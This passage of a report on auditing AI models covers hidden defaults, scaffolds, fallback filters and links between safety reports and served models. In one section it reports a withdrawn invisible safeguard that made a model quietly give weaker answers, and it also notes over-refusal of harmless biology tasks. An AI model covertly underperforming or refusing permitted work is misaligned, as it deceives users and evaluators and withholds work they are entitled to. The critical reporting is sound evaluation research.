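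A tester who never sets the effort level can still end up comparing models at different levels. When a request leaves it out, Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort but its successor, Opus 5.5, runs at medium, so rerunning such a script with only the model's name changed gives an uneven comparison. Specifying "high" in both requests fixes this for Opus, but not for Sonnet, because Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same setting no longer produces the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5.

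### Claude Code's default, March and April 2026

Anthropic confirmed that lowering the default reasoning effort in Claude Code caused some of the problems users complained about in spring 2026. When it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In its own tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks.

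Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company then made the setting easier to see, yet most users stayed on medium, though they could have switched back to high at any time. On 7 April it restored high as the default and called the earlier change "the wrong tradeoff". Defaults matter to an auditor because they can determine what most users get, even when users are free to change them.

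Claude Code sends its effort level to the API with each request, so Anthropic could change what the tool's users received without altering the model or the API. The default effort levels of the tool and the API diverged again on 16 April, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and made xhigh the default in Claude Code, while the API's default for the same model is high.

Two other changes overlapped with this one. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made Claude forgetful by repeatedly deleting its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. An automated test without a long pause would never have triggered it. From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt included a new instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. If that means 3 percentage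 points on a test where the model scores about 70%, an outsider comparing runs on different questions would have needed about 3,700 questions per run to detect it.

Because the changes began and ended on different days, a test of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code dated only "April 2026" could have used any of five configurations. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company says users helped find them by sending specific, repeatable examples.

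### Settings that testers can still control

The traditional advice for a repeatable test is to set the temperature to 0, fix the seed and save the logprobs. Several of the newest reasoning models allow none of this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p (a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens) and any request for logprobs whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so testers cannot reduce the randomness of these models or monitor them by logprob tracking.

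A monitor could run GPT-6.1 Terra without reasoning and collect its logprobs, which would probably still reveal new weights. But Terra defaults to medium reasoning effort, so the monitor would be testing a mode that many users never see, and could miss a change in how long the model reasons.

Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Claude Fable 5.1 sets a non-default temperature. The model always reasons, and the API never returns the raw reasoning. Anthropic also adds a statistical watermark to the model's text on every platform that offers the model. It says the watermark does not change the text's meaning or quality.

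Testers can still choose the effort level, the instructions, the maximum length and how many times they ask. They may not be able to choose a version by date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. For these models, testers have to rely on repeated sampling where they once relied on temperature 0.

Some intermediaries drop a setting without returning an error, so the tester may not know that it had no effect. OpenRouter ignores any temperature that a customer sets for Claude Opus 4.7. Until 22 June 2026 it also ignored its own reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a second setting, verbosity, did control effort. A researcher who used the reasoning-effort setting to compare low and high effort before that date probably compared the default with itself, and might have concluded that effort makes no difference.

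### Scaffolds and question formats

Products often run a model inside a scaffold, software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or divides a task into parts. Claude Code is one example. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores from plain API calls still hold inside scaffolds. Gringras put questions on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy to the February 2026 API versions of six leading models. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 graded answers. Gringras published the plan for the main study in advance.

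Two of the scaffolds each changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several copies of the model together. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller tasks, gave these to separate "worker" calls and combined the results. It lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 answers.

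Much of that fall may have come from a change in the questions. Most were multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it divided them up, so the workers treated them as open-ended. To measure the effect of format alone, Gringras gave models the same items with and without options. Removing the options raised the score by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 points on sycophancy, but lowered it by 9.2 points on general knowledge. He graded multiple-choice answers by automatic matching and open answers with an AI judge, so the gaps reflect the whole testing procedure and don't show that a model is safer in one format than in the other.

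Individual models also differ widely from the averages. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Meta's Llama 4's by 18.8. Subtracting 7 points from every model's score to allow for scaffolding would have been wrong by 9.8 points for Opus and 25.8 for Llama. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration separately, and these two results strongly support that conclusion.

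Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keyword search instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. On a scale from 0 to 1, he estimated how well one combined safety score would generalise across the four benchmarks at 0.251, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to show whether such a score is useless or quite good. Claude Opus 4.6 was both one of the six models under test and the main model he used to build the test software, and he asks an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model.

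### The minimum record

A tester can save every request and response, but cannot record what happens inside the provider's servers. The cases above suggest the following minimum record.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The model name requested, any version or fingerprint returned, and the company and address that served it | An alias can move to another model, and hosts and resellers can serve something else |
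| The date, time and time zone of each request, and the version of any app or agent | Opus 4.6 had five configurations in Claude Code during April 2026 |
| The complete input, including instructions, tools and the scaffold's code | A scaffold can drop the answer options |
| Every setting, including those left at their defaults, and any that the service rejected or ignored | Leaving out the effort means high on Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5 |
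| The complete response, with token counts, the reason it stopped and any notice that another model answered | Token counts can reveal an effort setting that had no effect, and fallback can alter a score |
| The result of every attempt at every question | Others can then compare runs question by question |
| The grading rules, with the treatment of timeouts and missing answers | A different way of detecting refusals can reverse a finding |

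If the grader is an AI model, the tester needs to record the same details for it as for the model under test, because its provider can change it too. Saving the full answers as well as the grades lets another team regrade the answers, even after both models have been retired. If a prompt or answer is too dangerous to publish, the tester can keep it private and show it to a regulator or to a company that disputes the result.

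## Filters and fallback models: the independent tests of Claude Fable 5

A tester who records every prompt and setting can still attribute a score to the wrong model, because another model may have written some of the answers. Most of the organisations that tested Claude Fable 5 had to deal with this. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes it as one of two configurations of the same weights. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safety classifiers, while the other configuration, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small number of vetted partners.

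Those classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When one flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in Fable 5's place, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's apps switch automatically and show a notice naming the model that answered. The API by default returns a refusal with a category of reason, but developers can turn fallback on. Claude Code, which some testers used, switched automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Testers who didn't search that log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

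Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and for the time being it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Most customers rarely ask about either subject, so the fallback rate on a science test could be very high even if the average over all sessions is low.

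### The invisible safeguard

At launch Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users would not see. It covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing the chips that run them. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers whose safety measures might be weaker than its own. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June before Anthropic replaced it, Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three ways to do this: changing the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

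A benchmark of AI research skills, however, could consist almost entirely of such requests. Sayash Kapoor, who had helped to expose the flaw in the GPT-4 prime-number test, objected that evaluators could not tell whether the model had failed a task or Anthropic had blocked it. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) felt a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't. Kapoor's objection matters more for auditing, because testers can count visible refusals and decide how to treat them, but they would record a deliberately weakened answer as an ordinary failure.

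Anthropic dropped the invisible safeguard within two days. In statements reproduced by Willison, it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people probing it. With an invisible one, Anthropic said, it could aim more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false alarms. It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

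The original reasoning has some merit, because a refusal shows an attacker roughly where the boundary lies. But this is also true of refusals by the cybersecurity and biology filters, which Anthropic had made visible from the start. Anthropic considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic but was uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development were, so it is hard to see why the safeguard against those risks needed to be more secretive.

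Anthropic rewrote the system card on 11 June to describe the new arrangement and noted the change in a changelog. Anyone citing the card for how Fable 5 worked on launch day therefore needs the earlier version. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both models after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. By then, testers without early access had had about three days to run their tests.

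### How testers counted the flagged tasks

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, in support of Anthropic. It turned fallback on and counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's result. The two models together scored 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests, and took first place. About 8% of tasks triggered a fallback, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, the fallback rate was 9% and the score was 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8's own. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions in both results, so the lead must come almost entirely from the other 91%.

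Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one with fallback and one that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 correctly answered the questions that make up this 37.6-point gap, so the filters must have blocked at least that share of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, where few tasks touched a filtered subject, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

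Anthropic's own cybersecurity results also depend on this choice. For its launch announcement, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests and reported that the model made no progress on the tasks. The system card reports that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 in this field, because Opus 4.8 carries out the tasks. Both statements are accurate, but neither measures what Fable 5's weights can do.

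The software company Tessl left refused tasks out of its averages. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Fable 5 refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished, a refusal rate under 3%. If Tessl had scored those refusals as zero, Fable 5's average would have been 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would have scored higher overall as long as it averaged more than 32 on those 26 tasks.

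### The Agents' Last Exam figures

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on long professional tasks done on a computer, such as producing a 3D model or a financial workbook. An agent passes a task only if it earns full credit. Fable 5 in Claude Code had a pass rate of 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 stepped in. If *q* is the share of diverted tasks, *a* the pass rate on the rest and *b* the pass rate on the diverted ones, the overall rate should be

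*a*(1 − *q*) + *bq*

With *q* at 35%, this comes to 21.0%, one percentage point below the 22.0% in the paper. To get 22.0%, *q* would have to be about 15%, or between 13% and 17% allowing for rounding.

The mismatch is small in terms of tasks, because the public set has only 152 and one percentage point is about a task and a half. The two pass rates are consistent with 23 passes on 101 undiverted tasks and 9 on 51 diverted ones. These counts are a reconstruction, but they add up to exactly 152 tasks and put the diverted share at 34%. Their 32 passes are one or two fewer than the overall score implies. Repeated attempts may explain the difference. Fable 5's 20.9% on a group of 55 tasks equals 11.5 passes, which suggests that Sun and colleagues averaged several runs of some tasks. The 35% could therefore be right, and a list of which model worked on each task in each run would show whether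 it is.

The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% is also a poor measure of how much the filters reduced performance, because the diverted tasks were largely scientific and may have been harder or easier than the others. To measure the effect, a tester would have to run the same tasks with the filters on and off.

### Bounds on the missing answers

A tester who cannot switch the filters off can still work out the best and worst cases. Suppose a classifier diverts a share *q* of the tasks and the model's accuracy on the rest is *a*. At worst, the model would have failed every diverted task, and at best it would have passed them all. Its accuracy on the whole test therefore lies between

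*a*(1 − *q*) and *a*(1 − *q*) + *q*

For Agents' Last Exam, with *a* at 22.8% and *q* at 35%, the range is 14.8% to 49.8%. GPT-5.5's score of 24.0% is well inside that range, so the test cannot show which model would do better if neither had filters.

| Test | Accuracy on undiverted tasks | Share diverted or refused | Possible accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, reported share | 22.8% | 35% | 14.8% to 49.8% |
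| Agents' Last Exam, share implied by the scores | 22.8% | 15% | 19.4% to 34.4% |
| Tessl's tasks | 92.9 | 2.8% | 90.3 to 93.1 |

The range is always *q* wide, however many tasks the test contains. Chance adds further uncertainty, since with about 100 undiverted tasks, a pass rate of 22.8% has a standard error of about 4 points.

The range narrows if we assume that Fable 5 would have done at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the diverted tasks. The blended score then becomes the lower limit, and the range for Agents' Last Exam is 21.0% to 49.8%. This assumption is reasonable for a stronger model, but LatchBio's and Tessl's results show that a model can be stronger on some tasks and not on others.

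Opus 4.8 scored higher than Fable 5 on 16% of Tessl's tasks. LatchBio, which publishes biology benchmarks, found that the later Fable 5.1 avoided many of the reasoning errors that Claude Opus 5 made, but refused many biology tasks, including harmless ones.

The range is wider when a tester publishes only a blended score *S* and the fallback rate *q*. An unknown number of the correct answers then come from the fallback model, so the limits become *S* − *q* and *S* + *q*. For Artificial Analysis's result on Humanity's Last Exam, the range is 44% to 62%. Publishing the score on the unflagged questions as well would halve the width of the range.

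None of this works for an invisible safeguard. The tester doesn't know *q*, so the score sets no useful upper limit on what the model could do without interference.

### Private tests and the 30-day rule

A new Anthropic rule on data retention, not the filters, kept ARC Prize from publishing a verified score for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any future models at least as capable. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, keeps some of its puzzles private and requires every provider it tests to agree to retain no data. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it declined to run those puzzles through Fable 5 but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the private puzzles.

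Private questions protect a test from contamination. If a model has seen the questions in training, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Sun and colleagues therefore publish only about 10% of their 1,490 tasks, and they move private tasks into the public set as they retire older ones.

Anthropic keeps the data so it can detect attacks spread over many requests, each of which looks harmless alone. It promises not to train new models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. ARC Prize could have accepted those promises, but it had no way to check them. A zero-retention agreement also rests on trust, though it leaves less data to leak or misuse.

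The obstacle seems to have been the rule rather than a general objection to Anthropic. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported verified scores for that model, including 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest any model had reached. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists Opus 5 as compatible with zero data retention. The rule therefore prevents some private tests of the models Anthropic considers most capable.

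### New filters on the same weights, July to September 2026

Fable 5 returned in July with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Its score on BridgeBench, an independent benchmark, fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The classifier had diverted nine of the 12 tasks, and BridgeBench scored each of them as zero. A plain average with nine zeros in 12 cannot exceed 25, so BridgeBench must weight its tasks unequally or calculate the total in some other way. Either way, Fable 5 must have done very well on the other three tasks. The 60-point fall strongly suggests that the filter had changed, but it is almost no evidence that the model had become weaker.

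The company Mercor found a smaller fall on APEX-SWE, its software engineering test. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a score of 65.5% in June, plus or minus 6.2 points. After the model returned, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported 54.8%. Chance may explain part of the difference, but nearly all the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's data, where scores dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores for connecting pieces of software barely moved. On a separate test of legal, banking and consulting work, Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before.

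The drop on Mercor's tests was mainly in the debugging score, as would happen if a classifier mistook debugging for hacking. A general loss of ability would probably have lowered the scores on both tests. Mercor's score probably fell less than BridgeBench's partly because Opus 4.8, which scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE, could still complete some of the diverted tasks.

The next change instead loosened the biology filter. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, now Opus 5. In the notation of the first section, Anthropic had changed *f* but not *w*. A June score on a biology test was out of date by August,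 both because the filter let more requests through and because a better model answered the ones it still stopped.

The 85% figure describes ordinary customers' requests. Graduate-level questions are more likely to be in the areas that Anthropic still blocks, so a tester cannot use the figure to predict how far the rate would fall on GPQA Diamond.

### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic measured the effect of its filters when it released the next version on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which an earlier,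 less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards had intervened.

paddo argues that the gap is real because each score has a standard error of only about two points. That is too confident. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points if the runs were independent, and chance alone would then produce a gap of 5.1 points about one time in 14. Anthropic's explanation is more convincing than the statistics, because the company can see on which tasks the safeguards intervened. Outsiders can't see that from the two totals.

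On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task where these safeguards intervened, so the published scores are a lower limit on what the model can do without them. A customer who turns on fallback may also get better results than those scores suggest.

Fallback can also affect a safety score. According to paddo, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. On one test of whether a model resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, 23% of Fable 5.1's runs fell back to Opus 4.8, compared with 60% of Fable 5's. Differences between the two versions' scores on that test therefore partly reflect how often each fell back.

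When LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, most refusals on several of its benchmarks came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. If a tester records only "refused", the results don't show whether the model never started or was close to finishing.

These rates do not carry over to Fable 5.2, which followed in November. The share of tasks that a classifier stops depends on how Anthropic has tuned it at the time, as the changes between June and September showed. Interpreting Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 requires knowing how many tasks triggered a safeguard and how Anthropic scored them.

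Anthropic says that when the newer Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 falls back in one of its apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. One flagged message can therefore change which model answers the rest of a long test. In the API, a blocked request returns a stop reason and code 200, which normally signals success. A script that checks only for error codes could record the block as a wrong answer.

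### Filters or exemptions for evaluators

The argument for broad filters is that the model could be dangerous without them. Anthropic judged that an unfiltered Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups develop chemical or biological weapons. It could have held Fable 5 back until its classifiers were more precise, but it estimates that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers would have had to wait too, even though the model was dangerous mainly in other fields. Exempting evaluators from the filters also carries a risk, because an attacker might pose as an evaluator or steal an evaluator's account.

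Yet evaluators who can test only the filtered version cannot check the judgement that justifies the filters. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a reputation for powerful models, and its filters on AI development also restrict potential competitors. The unfiltered model matters to the public too, because filters protect nobody if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities this way.

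Anthropic already varies its safeguards by user. It gave some outside evaluators versions of the model that had not been trained to avoid harmful answers, and its verification programmes relax the filters for approved security and life-science organisations. But Anthropic decides who qualifies, and the programmes exist mainly for people who want to use the models rather than evaluate them, so an evaluator with an unwelcome question has no guarantee of access.

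An exemption for vetted evaluators is therefore justified for claims about dangerous capabilities, provided that it covers only the filters the test requires and that the evaluator protects the account. It would be the wrong setup for a claim about the product, since the public doesn't get the exempt version. The different scores answer different questions:

| How the tester treats flagged tasks | Question the score answers |
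|---|---|
| Counts the fallback model's answers | How well does the service work for a customer with fallback turned on? |
| Counts refusals as failures | How well does it work for a customer with fallback turned off? |
| Leaves flagged tasks out | How well does the model do on the tasks it is allowed to finish? |
| Tests the same weights without the filters | What could the model do if the filters failed or someone stole the weights? |

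Even the first two questions may have different answers for different customers. Anthropic says it is refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 partly by using "account trust signals". If a long-standing research account triggers fewer interventions than a new one, an evaluator's results could be better than the public's without any formal exemption. Running a sample of the same prompts from a new, ordinary account would help show whether this is happening.

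## Linking a safety report to the served model: two audits of provider documentation

Providers can run tests that most outsiders cannot, such as evaluating a model with its filters switched off, and they publish many of the results in system cards. But a regulator can rely on a system card only if it describes the model the provider is serving now. The regulator therefore needs a chain of custody, meaning evidence that links the evaluated model to the served one.

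Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split a safety claim into two parts. If a report states that a model refuses 95% of requests for weapons advice, the first part is that some system achieved that score, and the second is that anyone who uses the model's name will reach the same system. Good testing supports only the first part. If later readers have no way to establish the second, the claim may still be true, but nobody can tell which system it describes. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a claim unbound.

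### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how much companies disclose about the link between a safety report and the served model. It covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. Each developer's score is based on 29 questions, such as whether the company publishes a changelog and how much notice it gives before retiring a model. Hosts are scored on four separate questions.

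One person did all the scoring, using public documentation and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree.

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
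| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can request | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match an API answer to a safety evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most of these companies test for safety and publish the results. Anthropic comes closest to saying exactly what it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the resulting figures don't describe any single model that customers can call.

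The score of zero for matching answers to evaluations depends on a strict reading of the question. Under the scorecard's written rules, an outsider only needs to be able to connect the API model to a specific published evaluation. Anthropic arguably meets that standard for Opus 4.7, because it gives the model a fixed identifier and says it tested the released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall withhold the point because outsiders cannot verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the API match the ones Anthropic tested. An API response may include a dated identifier, but the provider writes it, so it isn't independent evidence of a match.

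Some of the scorecard paper's other results are less firm, though the problems don't affect the zeros. The paper gives two counts of the changelogs that describe changes in how existing models behave, four of nine in words and three of nine in the code beside them. It also calls Cohere the highest-scoring provider, which is true only by percentage. Cohere earned 22 of the 35 points available to it, and OpenAI earned 23 of 37.

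*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader survey of what developers disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so some of the fall may be due to these changes.

### From the GPT-5 system card to an API answer

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the scorecard. Suppose an auditor sends harmful prompts to the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and wants to compare the answers with OpenAI's published safety scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* calls the models it describes `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, and says the API gives direct access to the thinking model, so the auditor can work out which family of scores to use.

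The card does not identify the dated snapshot that produced those scores. The date in the snapshot's name is the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, so an auditor could reasonably guess that OpenAI tested that snapshot. But even a correct guess would identify only the weights. The auditor would still not know whether the API now uses the same system prompt and filters as it did during the tests, or which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied then, since those policies cover the whole service rather than a particular model.

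The link is weaker for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page describes a router that chooses a model for each request and is "continuously trained on real signals", such as when users switch models. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI thus designed the product to keep changing after publishing the card. The default model also changed, and the label "GPT-5" covered both the August and October 2025 versions described earlier.

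OpenAI could partly fix the link between the card and the served model by adding one line to the card with the identifier of each snapshot it tested. This would give the auditor a definite statement to check, though it would not prove that the API serves the same snapshot.

### The second audit

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a similar review of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 published a complete chain, which would include a versioned name for the model tested, an API identifier for the version being served, and an account of which changes lead the company to retest or narrow its earlier safety claims.

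The paper also describes four small tests of live services, each of which found variation that outsiders could not explain:

- Some answers steered the user away from a harmful request without refusing it. The model may have learned to do this in training, or a system prompt or classifier may have caused it.
- DeepSeek V3 behaved differently on different endpoints. The hosts may have used different filters, instructions or numerical precision.
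- A single deployment behaved differently depending on the language of the prompt. This could come from the model's training or from a filter that works better in some languages.
- Answers changed over 30 days, although the researchers used settings meant to remove randomness. The provider may have updated something, or rounding on the servers may have tipped a few close choices between tokens.

The researchers also could not tell whether an earlier safety evaluation covered the behaviour they saw, because no provider had publicly linked its service to a tested version.

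Both audits rely on public documents, so a company gets no credit in either for keeping complete internal records or for showing them to a regulator in confidence.

### Names that outlast the model

DeepSeek introduced the API name `deepseek-chat` in May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name in the 19 months that followed. By April 2026 it pointed to the new V4-Flash model, and DeepSeek (2026) announced that the name would stop working on 24 July.

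The model behind a new name can also change. DeepSeek later redid V4-Flash's post-training and released the result, dated 31 July, in the API but not in its app or website. When DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Pro in August 2026, it told developers that "Model names remain unchanged". DeepSeek announced these changes, so a careful reader of its changelog could have followed them.

Dated snapshots are more stable, but the systems that serve them also change. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of the fingerprints that OpenAI attaches to some responses, querying six model names with the same prompt, seed and settings between March and May 2026. Each dated snapshot still returned 37 to 163 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of the responses under any name.

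A snapshot's behaviour did not necessarily change 163 times, because OpenAI has not documented exactly what a fingerprint covers, and a server upgrade could alter it without altering any answers. But an auditor can't use a signal that varies this much to tell when a result has gone out of date. The fingerprints were more useful for checking which snapshot an alias pointed to. Of the 137 that appeared under the plain name `gpt-4o`, 121 also appeared under the August 2024 snapshot and none under the two other dated versions, which fits OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API.

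In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit of a dated snapshot still held a year later. GPT-4.1 read a startup's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while Facchini varied only the founder's name, pronouns and university. The September 2025 and September 2026 runs used the same prompts, with 5,400 requests each. In both years, the model offered more money to founders from elite universities. By 2026 this premium had shrunk by about a fifth, and the overall pattern of bias differed significantly.

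The 2025 run did not save the identifier that the API returned, so only the program's code shows which snapshot it requested. Facchini therefore treats a change in how OpenAI served the model as a likely but unproven explanation. Even so, the result raises a problem for rules that treat an audit as valid for a fixed period, such as New York City's, under which a bias audit of hiring software counts as evidence for up to a year.

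Customers also can't count on the notice periods that providers advertise. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 snapshot and Mistral Large, the provider promised six months' notice and gave three. OpenAI did not say whether its exception for safety or compliance applied. Both promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit. Facchini examined the contracts of six firms and found none that guaranteed a stable model.

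### The same model at different hosts

An auditor may test a model through one company's service while the public uses it through another's. The two services can differ even when both companies are honest about the model's name.

Hosts retire models on their own schedules. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere's Command R stayed on Bedrock for 11 months after Cohere retired it. This longer availability can help investigators repeat old tests, but it also means that a developer's retirement notice doesn't show that the public has stopped using the model.

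Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service also applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. A test through Azure could therefore produce fewer harmful answers from the same weights, and the result would not apply to a product built on OpenAI's API.

Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves each model. It lists OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at MXFP4, a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same model without stating the precision. Since Together publishes this information, the other hosts cannot easily cite technical difficulty as a reason for omitting it. Replicate gives each deployment an identifier computed from its contents, a method the next section explains.

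*The Name Is Not the Model* describes how much a model's answers can differ between two API routes. In June 2026, a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro through OpenRouter and through Google's own API, with the same system prompt and temperature. Eleven AI models graded the answers. The median grader judged 57% of the OpenRouter answers harmful and 12% of Google's. Switching off the filters that Google lets customers adjust barely changed the rate for Google's API, so those filters probably don't explain the gap.

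OpenRouter labelled its responses with a dated version of the model. Over 12 days, the share of requests that this version agreed to answer fell from 57% to 19%, by a simpler automatic measure. The later figures come from single runs, and the experiment covered only one model and one gateway, with a system prompt designed to make the model comply. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, but an auditor could not safely have applied the result from one route to the other.

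### Terms that restrict testing

Outsiders could fill some of these gaps by testing each service themselves, if the terms of service allow it. Six developers restrict benchmarking in their terms. Only Cohere mentions it explicitly, banning use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five restrict it through clauses about competing products. Together AI, which hosts models, also prohibits benchmarking.

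Abraham and Bucknall point out that companies enforce these clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its rule on competing products, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case does not show that Anthropic would treat a university the same way. A researcher who depends on one account for a long project might still not want to risk losing it.

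Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour that would legally protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

The commercial condition would exclude useful work. Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and Mercor are companies, and their tests supplied much of the public evidence about Claude Fable 5's filters. Requiring testers to publish their methods and declare their interests would protect the public better than requiring them to be non-commercial. Notice to the provider should come after the data collection, because a provider notified beforehand could recognise the testers' accounts and treat them differently.

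### What a test before an update can prove

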